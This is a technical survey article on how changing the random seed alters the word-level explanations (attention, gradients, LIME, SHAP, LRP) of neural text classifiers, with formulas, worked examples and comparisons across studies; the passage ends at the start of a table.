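# Random-seed sensitivity of neural text models: why identical training runs can reach the same decisions for different reasons

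## What does a random seed change in a text model, and what is an explanation of its decision?

Random-seed sensitivity is the tendency of a neural network to come out differently when it is trained again on the same data with the same settings but a different random seed, the number that starts the random generator. Two text models trained this way, for example to sort film reviews into positive and negative, usually score about the same and give most texts the same label. Researchers have known for years that scores vary slightly between seeds. Since 2019, a smaller body of work has looked at the words on which the trained models seem to base their decisions, and these can differ greatly between seeds.

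Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, show two sentiment classifiers of this kind that are both correct and highly confident about a text, but whose attention is on completely different words. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, show which words matter most to each model in a similar pair. One review opens "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn" and later describes the film's subtler touches as "coloring rather than substance". Both models call it positive. For the first, the most important quarter of the text consists of "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the second, it consists of "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn", and "def" and "tly", the two fragments into which the model splits "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" appear in both lists.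 On another review, however, about an "infectious cultural fable", the two models have the same five words at the top.

### What the seed controls

A computer's random number generator is an ordinary program that normally produces the same sequence when it starts from the same number, called the seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) describes how this sequence is used in training a neural network. The sequence typically sets the initial weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It may also determine which training examples are grouped into each minibatch, the small set of examples used for one update of the weights, and therefore the order in which the data are used. It may also select the units switched off by dropout, a method for limiting overfitting that disables a random share of the network's units, commonly 10 percent, at each training step. A run is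 one complete training with one seed. Repeating the seed does not always reproduce the run. Bethard notes that TensorFlow, a widely used software library, has a history of producing different results from identical seeds, especially on graphics processors.

The number of weights the random number generator sets depends on where training starts. Madhyastha and Jain trained fairly small networks, some convolutional (they slide filters over neighboring words) and some recurrent (they process the text word by word). These networks started with ready-made word vectors and random values for all other weights. Most text classifiers since then start from a pretrained transformer, a stack of layers that has already learned from a very large body of text. BERT is the best known, RoBERTa is a later model of the same design, and CamemBERT is a French one. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further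 on one task. The only new weights are in the classification head, a small layer added on top to turn the model's internal representation into a label.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) report in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* that 2,048 of the 340 million weights in the larger version of BERT start at random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. That is 0.0006 percent of the weights, so two fine-tuning runs begin as almost the same network. They can still diverge, because fine-tuning in this setup changes all 340 million weights, and the data order and dropout affect every step.

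"Seed" also covers different things in different studies. Dodge and colleagues used separate seeds for the head's initial weights and the data order, and tried every combination. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, varied both at once. The seed also controls dropout in Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, and in Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. Zafar and colleagues changed the least. They redrew only the initial weights of the layers above the pretrained part, and trained at most the last two layers of that part. This matters when comparing the studies' numbers, because a difference between two of Zafar's runs and a difference between two of Bogaert's have different causes, even if both groups attribute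 them to the seed.

The random seed has almost no effect on some older classifiers. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) points out that logistic regression and support vector machines produce the same model every time they are trained on the same data. Random forests vary between runs because they draw random subsets of the data and the features.

### What counts as an explanation

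In this literature, an explanation is a list of scores, one for each word of a text, meant to show how much each word counted towards the model's decision. (Models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some studies average the scores of a word's pieces to get one score for the word.) An attribution method is the procedure that computes these scores for a trained model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution for a network F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). The definition doesn't specify how to calculate a contribution, and the methods below calculate it in different ways.

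Attention weights are the simplest to obtain, since the model already computes them. To combine information from many positions in a text, the network gives each position a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights, αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which are positive and sum to one. It then multiplies each position's vector by its weight and adds up the results. Madhyastha and Jain's classifiers have one such layer with a linear link to the prediction, so it is natural to read a large weight there as a sign of an important word. A transformer is harder to interpret this way because it has many layers, each with several attention heads, which are parallel units that compute their own attention weights. Researchers still debate whether attention alone is a valid explanation. Bogaert and colleagues also use "attention" more broadly, to mean the importance of a word under any method.

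Input gradients measure how fast the model's output would change if the vector representing a word changed slightly. The gradient for each word is also a vector, which researchers reduce to a single number, such as its length. The two word lists for the "suspense yarn" review come from this method. Its known weakness is that a gradient describes only how the model behaves very close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, so x is responsible for the change. But the function is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the method assigns x no importance.

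Integrated Gradients is their remedy. One chooses a neutral baseline x′, for text perhaps a vector of zeros, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference to be explained. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The user chooses the baseline. Zafar and colleagues, for example, used the vector for an unknown word.

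Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it passes on shares of the output value instead of gradients. It divides that value among the units of the layer below and continues layer by layer until it reaches the words. Fixed rules determine how each type of layer divides its share, and the total must stay the same at every layer. Bogaert and colleagues used a version adapted to transformers. Loncour and colleagues note that LRP is deterministic, so the same model and text always give the same scores. If the LRP explanations of two runs differ, the cause is a difference between the trained networks, though that difference may have little to do with how they decide.

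LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a model's decision using only its inputs and outputs. It deletes random sets of words from the text, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, usually limited to a handful of words. The linear model needs to match the original model only on texts close to the one being explained.

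SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are the features of the input, here the words. For a text of M words, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words and f(S) is the output the model would be expected to give if it knew only the words in S. Suppose a review contains two words of praise and either one is enough to move the output from 0 to 1. Each then gets a score of one half. The catch is the number of sets, which is above a million for 20 words, so Lundberg and Lee offer approximations. Kernel SHAP samples the sets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. With the settings of Zafar and colleagues,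 a text of 20 tokens takes 2,088 samples. Deep SHAP is faster but passes values back through the layers of the network.

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs, while attention weights, gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and Deep SHAP need access to its internals. Madhyastha and Jain use the phrase "black-box interpretation methods" in a study of attention, gradients and LIME, so it should not be taken literally in the 2019 literature. Zafar and colleagues distinguish more carefully between gradient-based and model-agnostic methods. Methods that sample add their own randomness, so a second LIME explanation of the same model may differ from the first, whereas attention weights and plain gradients are fixed once training has ended and dropout is off.

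### Equal accuracy, equal labels, equal functions

Two runs that differ only in their seed are often called "the same model". This can mean that they are equally accurate, that they give a particular text the same label, or, much more strongly, that they compute the same function on every possible input.

Accuracy is the easiest to check. Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT 200 times to tell news from opinion in Belgian press articles. Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 percent across the 200 runs, a statistically significant difference. The 100 runs closest to one another ranged from 95.0 to 95.7 percent, which was not a significant difference. Runs whose test accuracies do not differ significantly are equivalent runs. Equivalence also depends on the test set, since a larger set would reveal smaller differences and some of the 100 runs might no longer qualify.

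Classifiers with equal accuracy can still disagree on individual texts. Two classifiers that are each right 84 percent of the time could in principle make their mistakes on entirely different texts and agree on only 68 percent of all texts. McCoy and colleagues found much higher agreement when they fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and an average pair agreed on 93.1 percent of the labels. Agreement depends heavily on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) compared five runs of a large RoBERTa model. Pairs agreed on about 98 percent of film-review sentences but on only 72 percent of the examples in RTE, a small inference dataset where accuracy also varied widely with the seed.

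Explanation scores usually explain the label that the model chose, so if one run labels a review positive and another labels it negative, there is little reason to expect the same words to stand out. Researchers therefore compare explanations on concordant texts, which all the compared runs label the same way. Loncour and colleagues call these "compatible texts". Comparing more runs leaves fewer of them. An average pair of McCoy's runs agrees on 93 percent of examples. All 100 runs correctly labeled the same 6,526 of 9,815 examples, so at least 66 percent are concordant across all of them. Concordant texts are probably the easier part of the data, and results on them may not carry over to the rest.

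Functional equivalence is far more demanding, since it requires two networks to give equal outputs for all inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who define it this way, argue that an attribution method should give functionally equivalent networks the same scores. A single input on which the outputs differ is enough to refute equivalence, though no finite test set can establish it. McCoy and colleagues found such inputs by testing their 100 runs on sentence pairs for which a crude rule (if the words overlap, the first sentence implies the second) gives the wrong answer. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent across the runs. Later work on the same runs, discussed in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), separates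 a group that used syntax from a group that treated a sentence more or less as a bag of words. The two groups had looked nearly identical on the ordinary test data.

Zafar and colleagues call their pairs of models "almost functionally equivalent" because the models in each pair share between 88 and 98 percent of their predictions. This is a loose use of the term, since two models can assign the same labels on a test set and still compute different functions. They can even give different probabilities for a text they label the same way. Different explanations for such a pair therefore don't prove that an attribution method has failed.

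### The Rashomon set, and two standards for an explanation

Equivalent runs are one example of a broader effect. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that one dataset often admits many different models with similar error rates, and he named the effect after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film about conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform a task about equally well. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) defines "about equally" precisely. Two models belong to the same set if their difference on each chosen performance measure stays within a threshold fixed for that measure. Models in the set may differ in design, settings or training data. Changing the seed reaches only some of them, but it is a clean way to sample the set because a developer has no reason to prefer one seed to another before training. The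 paper accordingly classes the seed as an arbitrary choice in model design, rather than an intentional or conventional one.

Researchers judge an explanation by its faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how understandable and convincing people find it.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being plausible to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, and the words it highlighted included "Posting" and "Host". These are absurd reasons for the decision, but they were informative. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had very likely learned an accident of the data.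 With the "suspense yarn" review, the risk is that a plausible explanation is unfaithful. The second model's list, with "heart", "suspense" and the two halves of "deftly", is a more plausible reason to call the film good than "rather" and "coloring", but that is no evidence that the list is more faithful to the model it came from.

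## How is the difference between two runs' explanations measured?

The most complete procedure comes from Jérémie Bogaert's group at UCLouvain in Belgium. The group trains many runs and keeps those that are equally accurate. It then keeps the texts to which all of these runs give the same label, explains each of these predictions, and compares the explanations. Older studies skipped one or both of the filtering steps, so their figures may also include differences that come from unequal accuracy or different labels.

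### Selecting the runs and the texts

Bogaert and colleagues chose the training settings using seed 0. Their 200 runs, at about eight minutes each on one graphics processor, add up to roughly 27 hours of training. Madhyastha and Jain trained 10 runs for most of their experiments and 100 for a check. Zafar and colleagues trained only two runs for each combination of model and dataset, which gives one comparison per text and can't show whether the pair is typical.

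The accuracy filter is a test for the difference between two proportions. In a candidate set of runs, let a be the accuracy of the best run, b that of the worst, p the average of the two, and n the number of test texts. Bogaert and colleagues compute

z = |a − b| / √( p(1 − p) / n )

and call the runs equivalent if z is below 1.96. For all 200 runs z is 5.0, and for the 100 runs closest to one another it is 1.05. With their 1,000 test articles and accuracies near 95.5 percent, the rule allows a gap of about 1.3 percentage points between best and worst. With 10,000 articles it would allow only 0.4.

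The paper's formula leaves out a factor of 2. The textbook version has 2p(1 − p)/n under the root because both accuracies are estimates. The omission makes z about 41 percent larger and the filter stricter than intended. The 150 closest runs, for example, fail with a z of 2.07 but would pass with the textbook value of 1.46. Some of the published p-values also don't match the paper's formula. For the 150 most accurate runs, the formula gives a z of 2.5, a clear failure, but the paper lists a p-value of 0.086. Because all the runs are tested on the same texts, a paired test such as McNemar's would suit the purpose better. It uses only the texts that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. Still, the sets of 100 runs pass with either version of the formula.

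This filter excludes runs that learned the task noticeably better or worse than the others, since their explanations might differ for that reason alone. The remaining runs can still include some that score equally well by using different rules, like the BERT runs whose results differed only on sentences with subject and object swapped.

The label filter keeps only texts on which the runs agree, so that no two explanations justify opposite decisions. It can also remove texts that people find easy. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) gave ten short press excerpts to 100 runs and 42 human readers. The runs were unanimous on eight excerpts. One of the other two was an opinion piece that all the readers recognized as opinion, but 57 runs labeled it news. The researchers kept this text in their statistics but used only the 43 explanations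 that went with the correct label, a looser filter that discards runs instead of texts.

The remaining explanations of a text form a table with one row per run and one column per word. Bogaert's group computes the values with layer-wise relevance propagation. Because that method is deterministic, all variation within a column comes from training. LIME and Kernel SHAP use random sampling, so one would have to explain the same run several times to measure how much of the variation comes from the sampling.

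### Four measures on one example

Suppose two runs both label the five-word review "warm funny clever little film" as positive, with these scores:

| Word | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| funny | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| clever | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| little | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The runs agree on three words and have exchanged the scores of "warm" and "clever".

**Relative entropy** treats the two explanations as probability distributions P and Q over the words:

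H = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The measure is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as P puts more weight on words to which Q gives little. In the example, "warm" contributes 0.50 × ln 5, "clever" contributes 0.10 × ln(1/5), and the other three words contribute nothing. The total is 0.64 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The measure requires scores that sum to one. Attention weights already do, but gradients don't, so Madhyastha and Jain divided the absolute gradient scores by their total.

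Relative entropy is hard to interpret. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a word has zero weight in Q but not in P. It also usually changes when P and Q are swapped, although it doesn't here because B is A with two scores exchanged. The value expected by chance depends on how evenly the scores are spread. Randomly reassigning A's five scores to the words would give an average of 0.80 nats, so 0.64 is not much better than chance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is symmetric and cannot exceed 0.69 nats. Here it is 0.15.

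**Jaccard similarity** ignores the scores and compares only the sets of top-ranked words. If S and T are the two sets,

J = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

and the Jaccard distance is 1 − J. The top two words are "warm" and "funny" for A and "clever" and "funny" for B. They share one word out of three different ones, so J is 1/3 and the distance 2/3. Zafar and colleagues report the similarity for the top 25 percent of tokens, Madhyastha and Jain the distance for the top 20 percent. The latter's reason for looking only at the top is that most of the remaining attention weights are close to zero, so their order means little.

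The cut-off can determine the result. With only the top word, J in the example is 0. With the top three words, it is 1, because both runs have the same three words in a different order. Studies that set the cut-off as a percentage compare more words in longer texts.

**Pearson correlation** uses every score and asks whether words that are above average in one explanation are also above average in the other:

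r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two scores of word i, and ā and b̄ are their averages over the text. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for unrelated explanations. In the example the numerator is −0.005 and the denominator 0.155, so r is about −0.03. The agreement on "funny", "little" and "film" almost cancels the disagreement on the other two words. But a single value from such a short text is weak evidence of whether the explanations are related, because randomly reshuffling the scores produces correlations with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n words, which is 0.5 for five words and 0.14 for fifty.

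**Correlation with the mean explanation** extends this to many runs. It correlates each run's word scores with the word-by-word average of all the other runs' scores, then averages these correlations. The average excludes the run being compared because the run would otherwise be correlated partly with itself. In his doctoral thesis, *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers*, Bogaert (2025) prefers this measure to comparing all pairs mainly because it takes less computation, since 100 runs form 4,950 pairs but need only 100 correlations with a mean. He interprets the result as a measure of how much is lost by showing people only the average explanation.

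Correlations near 1 bunch together, so the group converts each one with the Fisher transformation, F = arctanh(r), before averaging. With m runs, an average F̄ and a standard deviation σ, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly tanh(F̄ − 2σ/√m) to tanh(F̄ + 2σ/√m). This interval shows how precisely the average is known, not how much individual runs vary. If F̄ were 0.7 and σ were 0.3 over 100 runs, the interval would be 0.56 to 0.64, but most individual runs would fall between 0.10 and 0.86. The wider range is the relevant one for someone who has trained a single model.

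The same measure works on shortened explanations, which keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. The choice of k matters here too. The 2026 comparison with human readers found lower agreement on the single top word than on all words. A high correlation over a whole text can come from agreement about which words are unimportant.

### Why the signal-to-noise ratio was dropped

The group's first candidate was a different measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, which Bogaert and Standaert (2024) borrowed from information theory in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*. The signal is the variance, across words, of each word's average score over the runs. It is high when the average explanation clearly separates important words from unimportant ones. The noise is the variance of a word's score across runs, averaged over the words.

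Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, showed with constructed cases that the ratio can miss whether the runs rank the words alike, which is what readers care about most. Suppose one run gives four words the scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and another gives them 3, 2, 1, 0. The two runs rank the words identically and their scores correlate perfectly. If the runs swap their scores for the second and fourth words, the scores become 5, 2, 3, 0 and 3, 4, 1, 2. The runs now disagree even on the top word, and their correlation falls to 0.12. But each word still has the same average and spread across the two runs, so the signal, the noise and their ratio do not change.

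In the first pair, the correlation is 1 even though every score in one run is two points higher than in the other. The signal-to-noise ratio, however, is affected by such a shift. A uniform shift hardly matters to a reader who looks at highlighted words, which is a good reason to prefer correlation, but it might matter to someone who reads the scores as amounts.

The ratio also has smaller problems. It grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. With few runs, it is too high because errors in the estimated averages count as signal. Averaging the noise over all words hides which words cause it. The 2025 paper therefore recommends correlation for comparing texts, models and methods, together with box plots that show how much each word's score varies in a particular text.

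### Putting the studies on one scale

The main studies differ in both their filters and their measures:

| Study | Runs compared | Accuracy filter | Label filter | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhyastha and Jain | 10 | none described | none described | relative entropy; Jaccard distance, top 20% |
| Zafar and colleagues | 2 | none described | yes | Jaccard similarity, top 25% |
| Bogaert and colleagues | 50 to 200 | yes, for subsets | yes | Pearson correlation between runs |
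| Loncour and colleagues | 100 | yes | yes | correlation with the mean explanation |

No calculation can add a missing filter afterwards, but some of the measures convert into one another. (Comparisons of whole attention heads need a separate score, because heads have no fixed order from one run to the next.)

Jaccard similarity is lower than most people would expect from the number of shared words. If two lists of k words have c in common, together they contain 2k − c different words, so J = c/(2k − c). The shared proportion is therefore c/k = 2J/(1 + J), also known as the Dice–Sørensen coefficient.

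| Jaccard similarity | Jaccard distance | Share of top words in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 0.14 | 0.86 | 25% |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 89% |

The first two rows show the chance levels. Two random selections of 20 percent of a text's words share 20 percent of their words on average, which corresponds to a J of about 0.11. Random selections of 25 percent give about 0.14. Chance levels are slightly higher for short texts, such as 0.15 for the top five of 20 words. In the five-word review, two random pairs of words would average 0.30, so the observed 1/3 is again barely above chance.

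Studies usually publish only averages of J, and converting an average somewhat overstates the shared proportion. The two film reviews from Zafar and colleagues described earlier have J values of 0.2 and 1. Their average of 0.6 converts to a shared proportion of 75 percent, but the models share a third of the top words in one review and all of them in the other, which averages 67 percent.

Correlations between pairs of runs also look like correlations between one run and the mean of the others, but the two are on different scales. Averaging cancels much of the variation specific to individual runs, so a run resembles the average of many others more than any one of them. Brain-imaging researchers face the same choice when they compare people's responses to the same story. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* describes the pairwise approach, and *The "Narratives"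 fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* points out that correlating each person with the average of the others gives higher values than correlating pairs.

The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Rescale each explanation so that its scores have mean 0 and variance 1 over the words, and suppose that any two runs correlate at r. Set one run aside and average k others. The covariance between the run and this average is r, since it is the mean of k covariances that all equal r. The variance of the average is the mean of k² terms: k of them pair a run with itself and equal 1, and the other k(k − 1) equal r. That comes to r + (1 − r)/k. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, of which the first is 1, gives the correlation with the mean:

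r / √( r + (1 − r)/k )

As k grows, the correlation with the mean approaches √r, where r is the pairwise correlation. A pairwise correlation of 0.25 thus corresponds to 0.5 with the mean, and 0.5 corresponds to 0.71. The pairwise correlation of 0.38 that Bogaert and colleagues measured for one article among their 100 closest runs becomes about 0.61 with the mean, although the runs' level of agreement is the same.

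The conversion assumes that r is positive, that there are many runs, and that all of them carry equal weight in the mean. The last assumption holds only roughly, because the published measure averages the raw scores, which gives more weight to runs with widely spread scores. For an individual run, the conversion also assumes that all pairs of runs correlate equally. The average over all runs doesn't require this, so different patterns of agreement can produce the same average. If 100 runs form two groups of 50, with identical explanations within each group and uncorrelated ones between them, the average correlation with the mean is 0.70, the same as if every pair of runs correlated at 0.5. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the runs follow two consistent ways of deciding or are generally scattered. Bogaert looked for such groups in a two-dimensional map of 100 explanations of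 one text and saw no clear ones, but he describes this as a very small analysis.

If the noise is independent between runs and between words, a signal-to-noise ratio can also be converted to a pairwise correlation by dividing the ratio by one plus the ratio. Bogaert's ratio of about 0.25 for his example texts would mean a pairwise correlation of 0.2 and a correlation with the mean of about 0.45. No such formula connects Jaccard similarity with Pearson correlation. In the five-word review, the top three words are the same in both runs, but the Pearson correlation is −0.03.

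## How much do explanations change in recurrent and convolutional classifiers?

In the small neural networks that were standard before pretrained transformers, changing the random seed replaced many of the top-ranked words in an explanation, and how many depended heavily on the dataset. Madhyastha and Jain carried out the first study devoted to this question in 2019. They varied the seed using the models, datasets and code from Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which argued against reading attention weights as explanations.

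### Ten runs on seven datasets

Each network has an encoder, which turns every word into a vector that also reflects the words around it. The encoder is either a convolutional network (CNN) or a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards. A single attention layer combines these vectors, and a final layer turns the result into a prediction. Madhyastha and Jain trained each network ten times, with up to 20 passes through the training data each time.

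A single seed set all the random number generators used in training, so the initial weights and the order of the data changed together. Rishabh Jain (2019), who is not the Jain of Jain and Wallace, lists the settings in *On Dynamics of Interpretable Neural Models*, the student project behind the paper. He also repeated runs with the same seed. The results were identical on the same machine and almost identical on a second machine, so hardware noise can't explain the differences between seeds.

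Accuracy varied as follows, with the standard deviation over the ten runs in percentage points:

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | CNN accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | film review: positive or negative | 179 | 89.8 ± 0.79 | 89.1 ± 1.34 |
| SST | sentence from a film review: positive or negative | 19 | 82.0 ± 1.01 | 81.9 ± 1.11 |
| AG News | article: world or business | 36 | 95.5 ± 0.23 | 95.5 ± 0.32 |
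| ADR Tweets | tweet: adverse drug reaction or not | 20 | 84.6 ± 2.65 | 84.7 ± 1.79 |
| Diabetes | hospital discharge summary: diabetes or not | 1,858 | 87.4 ± 2.26 | 87.7 ± 1.44 |
| Anemia | hospital discharge summary: acute or chronic | 2,188 | 90.6 ± 0.98 | 91.6 ± 0.49 |

The seventh dataset, SNLI, contains short sentence pairs for natural language inference. It appears only in the attention results.

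In most of these sets of ten, the runs differ too much in performance to count as equivalent. The best and worst of ten normally distributed values lie about three standard deviations apart on average, which suggests a gap of about 7 points between the best and worst CNNs for Diabetes. The accuracy filter of Bogaert's group would allow a gap of 1.6 points for that test set of 1,614 summaries. Only the CNNs for AG News and the LSTMs for Anemia come close to meeting the filter's limit. Some of the differences in explanations may therefore arise because some runs learned the task better than others.

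On ADR Tweets, accuracy is a poor guide to what a run has learned. About 88 percent of the test tweets mention no adverse reaction, so always answering "no" would be more accurate than the average run. Runs with similar accuracy may still differ a lot in how many reactions they find and how many false alarms they raise.

### Attention, gradients and LIME

Madhyastha and Jain studied attention most thoroughly. For each text, they computed the relative entropy between the attention weights of every pair of runs and averaged the results. This average was lowest on SST and highest on Diabetes. LSTMs were somewhat less stable than CNNs, and changing the formula for the attention scores had little effect. The Jaccard distance between the top 20 percent of words showed a similar trend. The paper graphs these results but has no table of averages, so the ranking of the datasets is more reliable than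 any exact value read from the graphs.

The experiment with 100 seeds covered attention in CNNs on SST, AG News and IMDB, but not Diabetes, and gave similar patterns. The first ten seeds are therefore unlikely to have been an unlucky selection, at least for those three datasets.

The Diabetes result is better explained by the words in the notes than by their length. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes. If so, the summaries of patients without diabetes, about 80 percent of the test set, contain no obvious words for attention to focus on. The large spread in accuracy may add to the effect. A text of 1,858 tokens also gives attention many words to choose from, but the Anemia notes are longer still, and the paper doesn't single them out.

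Madhyastha and Jain report gradient results only for SST and Diabetes, the two extremes, where the differences between runs closely followed those for attention. These results support the attention findings less than an independent method would, because the gradient for a word passes through the attention layer, which multiplies it by the word's attention weight. A word with a weight near zero therefore tends to get a small gradient too, and unstable attention leads to unstable gradients.

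LIME is more informative here because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. On the two datasets reported, AG News and SST, its top words also changed between seeds. However, the paper does not describe repeating LIME on the same run, so some of the difference may come from LIME's random sampling.

### What "40–60%" means

According to the paper's introduction, an average of 40 to 60 percent of the most important units differ between seeds. The introduction gives neither the measure nor the attribution method for this figure. It is probably a Jaccard distance, which the paper defines as a percentage and which is its only measure for comparing sets of top words. Rishabh Jain got a similar result in his project, where he trained a film recommender with ten seeds and compared the 10 percent of items that received the most attention. For confident positive predictions, the Jaccard similarity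 was about 0.5, which is a distance of about 50 percent.

If the figure is a Jaccard distance, the share of top words that differ between two runs is smaller than the figure. At a distance of 40 percent, 25 percent of each run's top words are missing from the other's list, and at 60 percent, about 43 percent are missing. In an SST sentence of average length, the top 20 percent is four words, and replacing one of them gives a distance of 40 percent. In an IMDB review of average length, it is 36 words, of which roughly 9 to 15 would be missing from the other run's list.

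The runs share far more of their top words than the 20 percent expected by chance, even if the 40–60 percent is simply the share of words that are missing. I still think a loss of a quarter or more of the top words is large for anyone who wants to quote them as the reason for a decision.

The paired examples in Jain's project, where two confident runs attend to completely different words, are therefore extreme cases. One is a review joking that the film *High Crimes* is generic enough to need a bar code instead of a title. Both runs call it negative, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. The project concludes that models "may use completely different routes to reach similar decisions", but different attention weights alone can't establish this. The published paper hypothesizes only that the models follow different optimization paths, which is a claim about training.

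### Why attention can change without changing the prediction

Jain and Wallace had asked whether a single trained network would have made the same prediction with different attention weights. In their example, an LSTM gives a film review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". They found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gives the same score.

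A little algebra shows why this is possible. Let hₜ be the encoder's vector for word t, αₜ its attention weight and θ the weights of the final layer. Leaving out a constant, the prediction for a task with two labels is

ŷ = σ( Σₜ αₜ sₜ ), where sₜ = θ · hₜ

and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The prediction depends on the attention weights only through one weighted average. Suppose three words have s-values of 2, 2 and −1. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 1.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The top word has changed, but the prediction hasn't. A review of 179 tokens leaves far more room for such exchanges. In an LSTM, even the vector for "was" can carry information from the rest of the review, so many words may have similar s-values.

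Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even where the network had put a large weight on one word. For the "waste" review it was 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. For many texts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights was close to its maximum of 0.69. In the diabetes task, however, moving attention away from signs of diabetes that the network had found did change the prediction.

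They also compared attention with gradients, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. On the classification datasets, the average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47 for LSTMs, and between 0.65 and 0.81 for a simpler network whose vector for each word depends on that word alone. This fits their suspicion that the encoder's mixing of words causes much of the disagreement. They acknowledge that many unimportant words may add noise to τ, and that gradients are not a ground truth for explaining a model either.

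### The seed as a baseline

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that a trained network would never produce these alternative weights. The attention layer learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace bypassed it and chose new weights separately for each text. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) makes the same objection. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that judging how unusual an alternative is requires knowing how much attention varies in ordinary training.

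To find out, they trained the LSTM with eight different initialization seeds. For each text, they took the largest divergence between the original network's attention and that of any reseeded network, and they plotted the results separately for positive and negative texts. They then compared these plots with the divergences that Jain and Wallace's search had achieved. An alternative attention distribution is remarkable only if it diverges from the original more than a change of seed would make it.

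On SST, attention was surprisingly stable across seeds, so the artificial alternatives stand out. On the negative class of Diabetes, changing only the seed produced fairly arbitrary attention, so the alternatives are much less impressive. This matches Madhyastha and Jain's ranking of the two datasets, and the difference between classes supports the idea that attention is least stable when a text has no decisive words.

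To test whether the networks need attention at all, Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained them with equal attention weights for every word. They then trained complete alternative networks to match the original's predictions while making their attention as different as possible from the original's. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. For the alternative networks, it shows the best F1 among those whose attention diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average.

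| Dataset | F1, learned attention | F1, equal weights | F1, alternative network | Divergence of its attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
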